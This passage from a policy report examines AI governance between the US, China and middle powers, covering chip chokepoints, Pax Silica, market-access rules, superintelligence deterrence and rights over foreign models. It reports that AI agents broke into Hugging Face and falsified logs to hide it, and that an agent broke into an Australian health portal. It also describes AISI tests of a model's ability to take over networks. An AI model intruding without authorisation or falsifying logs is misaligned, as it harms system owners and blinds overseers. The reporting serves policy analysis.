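If China stays outside the agency, the United States' extra gain from joining falls from 6 to 2, and Washington does better by refusing. The scores are invented, but they illustrate why it is hard to persuade Washington to accept a scheme limited to access. Such a scheme doesn't include inspection of China, which is the main gain that the United States cannot get by choosing its own customers.

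Keeping discretion over access hurts the United States even less when it reverses cutoffs quickly. Washington restored Fable 5 and Britain's early testing access within weeks, so it kept most of the goodwill it had gained by supplying models and could still interrupt the supply again.

Discretion also has a drawback, because customers who expect another interruption look for alternatives. For example, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence is the H200, a step below the company's best. Bessent said Chinese firms had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thinks the firms are many years behind, so the United States may keep this leverage for a while. Trump has suggested selling China the better Blackwell chips in two or three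 years, once newer chips have overtaken them, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

China would weigh the guarantee differently. It would give up almost nothing by promising not to cut other countries off from open-weight models they have already downloaded. Promising to keep publishing new weights would be a larger concession, because Chinese companies might later want to sell their best models as closed services. If the guarantee came with inspections, the inspectors might also learn Chinese secrets, which is probably the largest drawback for China.

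### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments have faced a similar calculation before, with more at stake. In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch offered the new UN Atomic Energy Commission a plan for giving them up.

Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. It would license and inspect less dangerous activities. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its knowledge of how to make them. The plan drew on a report by a group under Dean Acheson, a State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. Baruch added that violators must face swift punishment, and that no permanent member of the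 Security Council could use its veto to protect them.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite sequence. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months of the ban taking effect, then work out controls. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto over punishment in an organisation where the United States had far more allies. It also objected that foreign inspectors and managers would interfere in its economy. Under Baruch's stages, the Americans would have kept their bombs and knowledge during the transition, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop trying to build a bomb.

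At the end of December 1946 the Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether a different offer could have succeeded. Acheson and Lilienthal thought at the time that Baruch's demands on punishment and the veto made agreement less likely. David Holloway concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), his history of the Soviet programme, that Stalin wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans did. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither government would take the risks the other required for an agreement. Historians also dispute how sincere the American offer was, since the United States continued to build and test bombs during the talks.

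If Holloway is right and the weaker power is determined to catch up, better voting rules in an AI agency won't persuade it to stop. Bernstein's view leaves more room for negotiators, who could try to divide the risks into smaller steps.

The United States and China are much closer in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in nuclear weapons in 1946. China already builds frontier models, so it wouldn't have to trust a monopolist to share the technology later. But the dispute over which side should act first could easily return. China would want relief from chip controls before it admitted inspectors, and the United States would want inspections before it sold better chips. Negotiators could try to trade inspections of a few data centres for a limited number of chips, then repeat the trade if both sides kept their word.

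### The US-China dialogue

The two governments have started to discuss AI with each other instead. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue, and Bessent said then that he wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, TAG24 reported. Officials held the first session in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

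On 25 September the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the announcement. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both but used the ordinary name, AI.

The agenda has since grown. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. After the Shenzhen meeting nine days later, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military action that uses AI. Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden covered only the decision to fire nuclear weapons.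 The governments scheduled their next AI session for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

The arrangement is limited for now. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that current relations allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a working channel would require each government to make its large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

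An international agency would need the same reporting duties, thresholds and staff, so the dialogue could help to prepare for one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging precedent, because it needed an understanding between the superpowers but other states could still improve it. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967. Other states then pressed for changes, and the drafts of January 1968 added the duty to negotiate on disarmament.

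The dialogue could also leave other states with nothing. VOA notes that Australia has said an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal. The United States might warn China about a similar break-in at a Chinese ministry, but the new channel wouldn't require anyone to warn Australia. If the two superpowers can manage the accidents they fear most without involving other states, they will have less reason to fund an agency that also serves Australia or Kenya. American and Soviet negotiators took this approach in 1972, when they limited their own missiles in a treaty that gave no other state a role.

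In the short term, the dialogue seems more likely to replace an agency than to lead to one. The announced agenda doesn't include access for other countries or any way for them to take part. China's foreign ministry calls the dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, but Trump describes the two governments' shared position as leaving AI alone.

The dialogue is also fragile because it is linked to trade talks. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule, though Beijing also promised more cooperation on AI after the Shenzhen meeting, according to the same newspaper's *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A dispute over tariffs or minerals could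 therefore interrupt talks about runaway AI agents.

### What could change the calculation?

A serious incident might make both governments value restraint more, but the evidence from 2026 is modest. In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide it. About two months later the two governments agreed to create the incident channel. The break-in may have helped bring about that agreement, but Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to talk, and Trump was still rejecting international regulation in November.

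A worse incident might have more effect. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. By August 1963 they had agreed on a direct communications link and a partial ban on nuclear tests. But the Baruch Plan had failed even after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. An AI incident could also deepen the rivalry if each side blamed the other. Bessent already says attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models and concludes that American companies must stay ahead.

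The evidence on parity is mixed. Bessent said in May that he didn't think there would be talks if China were leading, but Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators claim Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. McGuire points out that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Neither a country that expects to win soon nor a leader that would have to give up its advantage has much reason to accept limits.

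Nuclear history suggests that rivals can agree to limits once they are roughly equal and neither expects to pull ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. AI may never reach such a stable balance, because a new model can change who leads within months and governments find it much harder to compare models than to count missiles. A shrinking American lead could therefore make both sides race harder for years before it made them willing to negotiate.

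Fear of losing control of AI could weaken the case for refusing inspection more than either parity or a single incident would. If an AI system that escaped its Chinese developers could damage American hospitals, Chinese caution would protect Americans directly. The United States couldn't secure that caution by choosing which allies may buy American models. It would need China's agreement and a way to check compliance. Inspection of China would therefore be worth more to the United States, which might accept inspection at home in exchange.

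Both governments now talk about the danger of losing control of AI. Xi wants AI development to stay "always under human control", and Bessent has listed uncontrollable agents as a possible subject for the dialogue. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements", though he has consistently dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. Neither government has accepted an international limit on its developers. The understanding on military decisions covers how armed forces use AI, and neither side has explained how the other could check that a human was involved.

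American policy could also change with the president. Trump has two years left in office, and his party lost ground in the November midterm elections. A successor might care more about legitimacy and consult allies before restricting a model. But the Biden administration wanted to keep the final decision too, as the control on model weights in its AI Diffusion Rule shows.

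## What leverage do middle powers have?

Neither superpower is likely to guarantee other states access to AI, or a role in overseeing it, without getting something in return. Middle powers can offer or withhold goods that AI companies need, entry to large markets, and help verifying agreements. Some researchers think these states could also punish anyone who tried to build superintelligence. Middle powers have more influence when they act together, so a superpower's easiest response is often to offer one of them a private deal.

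### Machines, chips, memory and power

American AI companies depend on foreign suppliers at several chokepoints, stages of production that one or a few firms control.

| What AI companies need | Who holds it | How the holder could use it | How Washington could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the most advanced chips | The Netherlands, through ASML, the only maker | Delay export licences or repairs | Withhold American parts, or threaten tariffs |
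| Leading AI chips | Taiwan, through TSMC | Ration supplies to American buyers | Use Taiwan's need for American military support; move production to the United States |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | South Korea, through SK Hynix and Samsung | Favour buyers whose governments guarantee access | Buy more from the American firm Micron; restrict sales of AI chips to South Korea |
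| Electricity and data-centre sites | The United Arab Emirates, Norway, Sweden and others | Attach conditions to permits and power contracts | Refuse chip licences, or build elsewhere |

Lithography is the strongest of these monopolies, but an export ban would take effect slowly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting machines tomorrow, a data centre in Texas would keep running. Stopping repairs would have an effect sooner. Chinese factories use more than 300 of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and without ASML's maintenance their output of working chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). If American chip plants could run without maintenance for even half that time, a Dutch repair ban would not have affected them during the 19-day shutdown of June 2026. The threat of a repair ban might still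 discourage a longer cut-off.

A Dutch embargo on foreign chip makers would also hurt the supplier, ASML, by stopping most of its sales. The company had revenue of €32.7 billion in 2025 and sells almost nothing in Europe (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026).

A host country could act much faster, since a grid operator can cut off a data centre in minutes. But it could probably do so only once, because companies would move their work and build the next site elsewhere. A safer approach is to make AI companies want the host to have dependable access. A company that has spent billions on a data centre in Norway has a reason to lobby Washington for an exemption when a new order threatens Norwegian customers. Anthropic's interest in getting its product back on sale helped end the June shutdown, though the company first had to make promises to the US government.

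Few poorer countries hold any of these chokepoints. Indonesia has large amounts of the nickel and silica sand used in chip making, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*, but other countries can supply both.

### How American law reaches foreign machines

The US government claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make abroad. Under its foreign direct product rules, such a product can fall under American export law if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a plant that depends on them. The maker then needs an American licence to sell it to particular countries or customers, even if neither the maker nor the buyer is American. A related rule covers foreign products that contain American parts.

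In October 2023 the United States applied the parts rule to ASML, restricting exports of two of its DUV models on the ground that they contained some American parts. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty. The Dutch government regained control of the licensing in September 2024 by adopting much the same policy. Its new rules borrowed the relevant American wording, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*.

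The MATCH Act, a bipartisan American bill introduced in April 2026, would go further by giving the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that make chip equipment 150 days to match American restrictions on China. If they did not, the Commerce Department could extend its authority to their machines and stop them from servicing equipment already in China.

These rules let Washington forbid a sale, but not force ASML to deliver a machine to an American customer. The Netherlands could therefore still withhold EUV machines from the United States, but it can no longer threaten to sell them to China instead, which would alarm Washington much more. American officials could also respond by holding back parts, since ASML builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego.

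China can put pressure on the same suppliers. Under decrees it issued in 2026, a foreign firm that drops a contract because of another country's sanctions risks severe punishment. ASML might then have to choose which country's law to break. China could also limit exports of raw materials, IO+ reports.

The Dutch government has started to look for partners. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said in November 2026 that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, a report by the Chinese state outlet Global Times. If the bill passes, the Netherlands will ask Washington not to enforce it and consider countermeasures with the EU. That would test whether European governments will make sacrifices to defend a chokepoint that only one of them owns.

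Brookings advises against using these supplies as a threat, because that would provoke the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. It expects that even a cautious coalition might face conditions on advanced chips, stricter cloud contracts, pressure through security ties and tariffs on semiconductors. It would rather have both sides see how much they depend on each other. Leicht doubts that this would restrain the current US administration, because he thinks it makes decisions too quickly and too personally for economic interests to constrain it.

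A written agreement might partly address both concerns. Forethought describes a "chips for frontier access" deal in which allies keep supplying chips and the United States keeps supplying models. Each side would know in advance what it would lose by stopping. The allies would still have to be willing to halt chip exports if Washington broke the deal, and their chip companies would lobby against a halt.

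### Does Pax Silica give its members a voice?

Many of these suppliers now belong to Pax Silica, a group that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and models. By September 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union.

Governments have joined the US-led Pax Silica initiative mainly for commercial reasons. Norway hoped for better market access, closer links to advanced supply chains and more political dialogue, according to *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (Norwegian Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries, 2026). *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative in a boost to AI goals* (The National, 2026) reported that Saeed Al Hajeri, a minister of state in the United Arab Emirates, expected faster approval for investments in the United States and "seats on the table".

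In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the founding text, signatories promise only that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to AI technology. The text gives members no vote, no right to consultation and no remedy if a supplier state cuts them off. Computer Weekly's *UAE signs Pax Silica declaration to advance AI-era security* shows that Britain had signed by January 2026. The US government still refused to exempt it from the June order.

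A draft State Department letter suggests that Pax Silica could also restrict its members. Brookings, citing an August 2026 Reuters report, says the letter is addressed to the 35 signatories of a broader American statement on AI. It says that a country cannot combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". China's new AI organisation is the likely target, but the wording could also cover an independent project among allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

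Pax Silica members have had some freedom in practice to take part in other initiatives. Norway and Finland both belonged to Pax Silica when they launched the Call, and Kazakhstan has joined Pax Silica, the Chinese organisation and the Call. None of these moves has yet harmed US interests much. Washington might react differently if Pax Silica members agreed to ration chip-making equipment.

In November 2026, Singapore signed a Pax Silica declaration on sensitive technology. Its ten signatories, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, support cooperating to enforce their respective protections and plan to set up working groups, according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The State Department proposed five groups, including one on security. These groups could let a South Korean official object to an American export rule before it took effect, but they could also help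 Washington get its existing rules enforced abroad. The November chip rule, which covered two of the signatories, gives little reason to expect much consultation.

In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, has said that the United States must make "American-led systems" the world's default. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the group non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and object that it leaves out Canada. For now, the group gives its members somewhere to discuss supply problems but no share in decisions about AI models.

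### Entry to large markets

Middle powers may have more leverage as customers than as suppliers, especially if they want oversight. In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU make entry to their combined markets depend on common safety rules. AI companies would have to test models before release and accept independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). LaForge and Orr also suggest shared testing facilities and incident reporting, and want the countries to agree on a position in time for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

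The EU already has part of this system. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of $50 billion could therefore face a fine of up to $1.5 billion.

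| | The EU's AI Act | LaForge and Orr's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Market covered | The EU | Several middle powers together |
| Before release | The developer evaluates the model; no general requirement for official approval | Testing, with independent audits, as a condition of entry |
| Who enforces | The European Commission | Not settled; probably each government |
| Strongest sanction | Fines and removal from the EU market | Exclusion from all the participating markets |
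| Legal position | In force | Most participants would need new laws |

The most important difference between the EU's law and LaForge and Orr's plan is when regulators can act. Under the EU's law, a company can normally release a model based on its own tests, and the Commission intervenes if something is wrong. LaForge and Orr would require an outside check before release. Their plan would also cover more customers, but it depends on countries such as Japan and India accepting much stricter rules than they have now.

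Market access gives governments the most leverage when AI companies have spare computing capacity and need new customers. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year, with 15% from the EU and another 15% from the other participating states. It would lose $7.5 billion in sales by leaving the EU, or $15 billion by leaving the whole group. If the required tests and audits cost $500 million, the company should comply in either case. It would lose less by leaving if computing power were scarce, because it could use the chips that had served those customers to serve others.

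The US government could also obstruct the tests with a request like the one it made in September about Britain's AI Security Institute. If the combined markets required a foreign test before entry, companies would have to delay sales there until Washington agreed, which would give them a reason to argue against such a request. The customers the rule is supposed to protect would also have to wait for access.

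Washington could respond with trade threats instead. The European Council on Foreign Relations observes that the United States has used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions even from Britain. A group as large as the EU and India could resist such threats better than Kenya could. Chinese companies would be harder to pressure, because a regulator can stop a local bank from using an open-weight model but cannot make every user delete it.

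Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that pursuing leverage over AI development is unrealistic for middle powers, and that their safety advocates should work on making the use of AI go well at home. He notes that domestic rules formally cover market entry, not development abroad. But a company that cannot afford separate models for Europe and America may have to change the model everyone uses. This effect would be strongest for tests and safety features that companies can add cheaply to every version, and weakest for rules that would make them lose their lead.

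Governments can also use their own spending as leverage. According to Brookings, EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. If they committed 1% of that to AI services that met agreed standards, they would create a market of €20 billion a year without borrowing. A purchasing rule could require a company to keep a local copy of its model or to help customers move to another supplier. World trade rules limit discrimination against foreign sellers, so governments would have to justify these conditions on security or performance grounds.

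### Deterring anyone from building superintelligence

Under one proposal, middle powers would go beyond bargaining over access and sign a binding agreement to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building artificial superintelligence (ASI). ASI means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

The argument starts from the fear that the first country to automate AI research will gain a permanent lead. Middle powers can't win that race, and none can stop it alone. They could support one superpower and hope that it respects their independence after winning, but they would also depend on it to keep its AI under control. If either loss of control or permanent domination seems likely enough, middle powers have a strong reason to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), even if doing so damages their trade.

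The middle-power agreement would complement a system for checking that nobody was building artificial superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the AI research institute MIRI, proposes one such system, which would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. MIRI wants the United States and China to lead its agreement, and the middle-power plan is meant to create enough pressure to bring them in.

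Members would first restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and imports of AI services from them. They would then agree on red lines for dangerous research, with a penalty for crossing each. The penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to use force in self-defence. They would impose penalties together so that no single member attracted all the retaliation.

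The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. On rough 2025 figures, the EU and India together would pass both thresholds, with about 21% of GDP and 23% of population. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would easily pass the GDP threshold but have only about 9% of world population. The population rule would therefore give India, or a large group of countries such as Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil, much of the power to decide whether the agreement took effect.

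Timing is a serious difficulty for economic pressure. If leaders in Washington thought superintelligence was two to five years away and would bring decisive power, they might accept very large economic losses to get it first. Supporters of the plan reply that sanctions could slow a superpower's programme and give members time to prepare stronger measures. Those measures would have to be frightening enough to stop a nuclear-armed country, and members' threats to use them would have to be credible.

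Force would also be hard to justify legally. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The plan would treat sufficiently dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to such an attack. Most governments would probably reject this, partly because a rival could use the same argument to justify bombing an ordinary data centre. A mistaken attack could also start a war, which the agreement was supposed to prevent.

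Forethought mentions a related idea for a later stage and credits it in a note to the AI Futures Project. Allies would demand assurance that they could destroy data centres in the United States if Washington stopped sharing frontier AI with them. Having this ability could make a promise of access more credible, but it is hard to imagine an American government agreeing while it still had a choice.

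The plan's trade measures also conflict with the goal of access. As long as the United States was not a member, restricting AI services from non-members would mean restricting Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. A Canadian hospital would lose access to the American model it uses because of a decision by its own government. States that mostly want dependable service would have little reason to join unless they were very worried about superintelligence.

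At a private meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, an unnamed policy adviser said that if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen" (BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*). The adviser concluded that Canada needed a coalition. Joint threats have sometimes worked. When President Trump threatened to take Greenland, European governments prepared trade measures and financial markets reacted badly. He settled for a security agreement, according to Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order*. But Europe was defending an ally's territory against an immediate threat, and its governments do not yet agree that superintelligence is a comparable danger.

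### Helping the superpowers check each other

Middle powers can also make themselves useful by hosting talks, testing models and checking that agreements are kept. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research grant applications, suggests they could serve as independent evaluators and neutral parties for verification. It cites Singapore, which brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to agree on priorities for AI safety research.

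Inspectors from a neutral country are most useful when neither superpower trusts the other's. If the United States and China agreed to pause a certain kind of training, a Swiss or Singaporean team could visit data centres in both countries and report only whether each had kept the agreement, so neither government would have to show its rival the results of every test. In return, the team's government could ask for a copy of the findings or a promise of access to frontier AI for its own citizens. It would have little leverage if another neutral country offered to do the same work without conditions.

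Britain wants to broker international agreement on AI. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, presented Britain to the UN General Assembly in September as an "honest broker" for a divided world, starting with frontier AI. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*.

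The G20 includes the United States and China, along with other major economies such as India, Brazil and South Africa. Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups prepared principles for governments to apply at home. At the 2009 London summit, countries pledged over $1 trillion to stabilise the world economy, according to the UK government's *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20*. Governments in that crisis could see their own banks failing, whereas the United States has less reason to accept AI rules if it still expects to benefit from staying ahead.

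On 30 November, UK Prime Minister Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree a compact on AI. His principles included human control, transparency and independent verification. He cited a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute said it believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could improve faster than people's ability to oversee it. He said the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act, according to HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*.

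Few people know what form the compact will take. British officials expect to start with private talks and build something like a "coalition of the willing", according to a Politico report described in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. A full G20 agreement needs American and Chinese approval, so the officials are unlikely to make a major move when Britain takes over the G20 presidency from Trump in December. A smaller coalition could begin sooner, but going ahead without the superpowers would give up the G20's main advantage.

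Britain has technical skill to offer, but China may not regard it as neutral. On the day of the honest-broker speech, Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States, according to The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. Britain's AI institute had recently missed its early test of an Anthropic model, so it could not promise China that it would see every important American system. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should instead help other middle powers coordinate. That role needs less trust from Beijing, and Britain could start by supporting the Call, which it did not sign at the launch.

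A country would also find it hard to threaten the superpowers and act as their neutral inspector at the same time. A coalition could divide these roles, so the Netherlands might press Washington over chipmaking machines while Switzerland hosts the talks. Its members could share the benefits, but only if they trusted one another to do so.

### The private deal

Imagine that the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea agree to limit exports of chip-making supplies and entry to their markets until Washington signs a guarantee of access for all of them. Each member values the guarantee at 10 points. Each expects to lose 2 points to American tariffs and other retaliation while the campaign lasts. If they stay together, they have a 60% chance of success, so each can expect:

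0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4

Washington now offers South Korea a private deal. Its companies and armed forces will get the newest American models, and the United States will drop its tariffs, if the country leaves the group. The deal is worth only 5 points to South Korea because a later president could cancel it. But 5 is more than 4, so South Korea leaves, and its memory chips are no longer part of the group's threat. The chance of success falls to 30%, and each remaining member can expect:

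0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1

Japan will now accept a private deal worth 2 points. If Japan's departure cuts the chance of success to 10%, staying is worth −1 point to each of the others, so they give up without being offered anything. Washington has ended the campaign with deals worth 7 points, whereas a guarantee for all five would have been worth 50. South Korea's deal may also be less secure than before, because no group remains to object if Washington breaks it.

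The numbers are invented, but countries do face the temptation to make separate deals. *Economic Power, Industrial Readiness, and Deterrence* (Buehrer and Forman, 2026) recounts that when the United States announced broad tariffs, most countries sought negotiated exemptions, while China was almost alone in retaliating. Even the suspicion that a partner is negotiating can break up a group. If South Korea expects Japan to leave first, staying is worth only 1 point to South Korea, so a much worse offer becomes attractive.

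A group can make its members lose more by leaving. Brookings suggests that members commit to buying from one another and lose access to shared computing power and markets if they stop contributing. If South Korea lost benefits worth 2 points by leaving, the private deal would be worth only 3 points, and it would stay. Washington would have to offer a deal worth more than 6 points before those losses. The group would need to set up its shared computing power and purchasing before the confrontation, since a promise of future benefits is easy to abandon.

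Members could also agree that none of them would accept access on terms that Washington refused to offer the rest. South Korea could still negotiate, but any terms it won would have to be available to Canada too. This rule would be difficult to enforce if a deal were secret or included military favours that only one country wanted. It would also need to cover members with little to offer, such as Kenya, if they joined. Washington would have no reason to offer them separate deals, so they would get nothing if the richer members settled privately.

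## Can a state control a system it does not build?

If a coalition resisted private deals and Washington agreed to negotiate, the members would have to decide which powers over foreign models to ask for. A state without frontier developers can learn a great deal about a foreign company's model and control how people use it at home. But it cannot stop the company from training or withdrawing the model unless the supplier state agrees, and even a formal right to do so may have little effect in practice.

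### Six rights

Control over a model can involve several rights, which a state can hold separately.

| Right | What the state needs | How the right can lose its value |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | A legal duty on the company or supplier state to report; staff who understand the reports | Reports arrive late or omit important details |
| To test | Early access, skilled testers and some compute | The company allows too little time or later changes the model |
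| To delay or veto a release | Legal power that the supplier state respects; staff who can decide quickly | The company uses the model internally, or the supplier state overrules the veto |
| To keep a service running | Binding promises from the company and the supplier state; regular checks on quality | The provider slows the service or substitutes a weaker model |
| To hold weights | A data centre, engineers and very good security | The copy becomes outdated, or its hardware stops working |
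| To leave | Another supplier, data it can move and a way to recover its money | Leaving costs more than staying |

Companies can satisfy a duty to inform while revealing little, because they usually decide which incidents matter. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, but if it is roughly right, a foreign ministry that relied on company announcements probably missed most of the incidents.

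A state can already veto a release within its own borders. The European Commission, for example, can order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market. But the company can still sell the model elsewhere and use it internally. A worldwide veto would need a treaty or a change in the supplier state's law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. An American agency with that power might protect Kenyans, but Kenya would have no vote on its decisions.

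The effect of a right to delay also depends on whether the clock restarts when a company submits a new version. Suppose a state has 30 days to object to a release, and its testers find a serious fault on day 25. If the clock doesn't restart when the company submits a fix, the testers have at most five days to check it. If every new version restarts the clock, a hostile government could hold up the model indefinitely by continuing to find small faults.

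A provider can also degrade a service without stopping it. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, calls this a "soft kill switch". The provider could slow the model's responses, quietly make it less accurate, or replace the best version with an older one. The supplier state could use these methods to weaken another country's armed forces while the provider denied doing anything unusual. One of Gupta's examples is Planet Labs, a satellite company that withheld images of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request.

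A customer can detect some of this by giving the model the same test every day. If a model normally answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, chance will usually move its score by less than two percentage points. A fall to 85% would therefore be a clear warning, while chance could explain a fall of one point. The customer would still have trouble proving the cause. For example, Fable 5 returned in July with a filter that blocked harmless programming requests more often, and Anthropic had a genuine safety reason for adding it.

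Holding the weights protects a state from such changes but doesn't always give it full control. Gupta compares AI with the Rafale fighter jets that India bought from France. France kept the source code for the radar and mission computer, so India needs French permission to make substantial changes, including adding its own weapons. A state with unencrypted weights has more control than India has over its jets, because its engineers can retrain the model. A state with an encrypted copy in a sealed machine is in much the same position as India.

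The right to leave a supplier is useful to a state only if it has an alternative. Before a hospital group can replace the model its records system is built around, it needs data that the new model can read, and time to test that model and retrain staff. A government can prepare by requiring suppliers to make data portable and by giving a second supplier a small share of the work. This costs more each year, but it makes a threat to leave more believable.

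### What Britain learned by testing

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the strongest example of a non-superpower state exercising one of these rights. According to NDTV Profit, it is the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating powerful models. Britain also has an unusual advantage because Google DeepMind, though American-owned, has its headquarters in London.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that AISI ran on the model in April 2026. In the first, models had to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

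The second kind of test linked many such tasks together. AISI built a simulated company network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to take full control, and estimated a person would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It took over the whole network in three of them, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

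Mythos Preview failed to complete another simulation, called Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of computers that run industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office systems. AISI also could not tell from the model's successes whether it could break into a well-defended company, because the simulated networks had no defenders and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms.

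A month later AISI tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version took over the company network in six of ten attempts and completed Cooling Tower in three of ten, which no model had done before. With only ten attempts in each test, the rise from three to six on the company network could be chance. But the success at Cooling Tower showed an ability that the April tests had not found, and a state with the right to test a model only once, before release, would have missed it.

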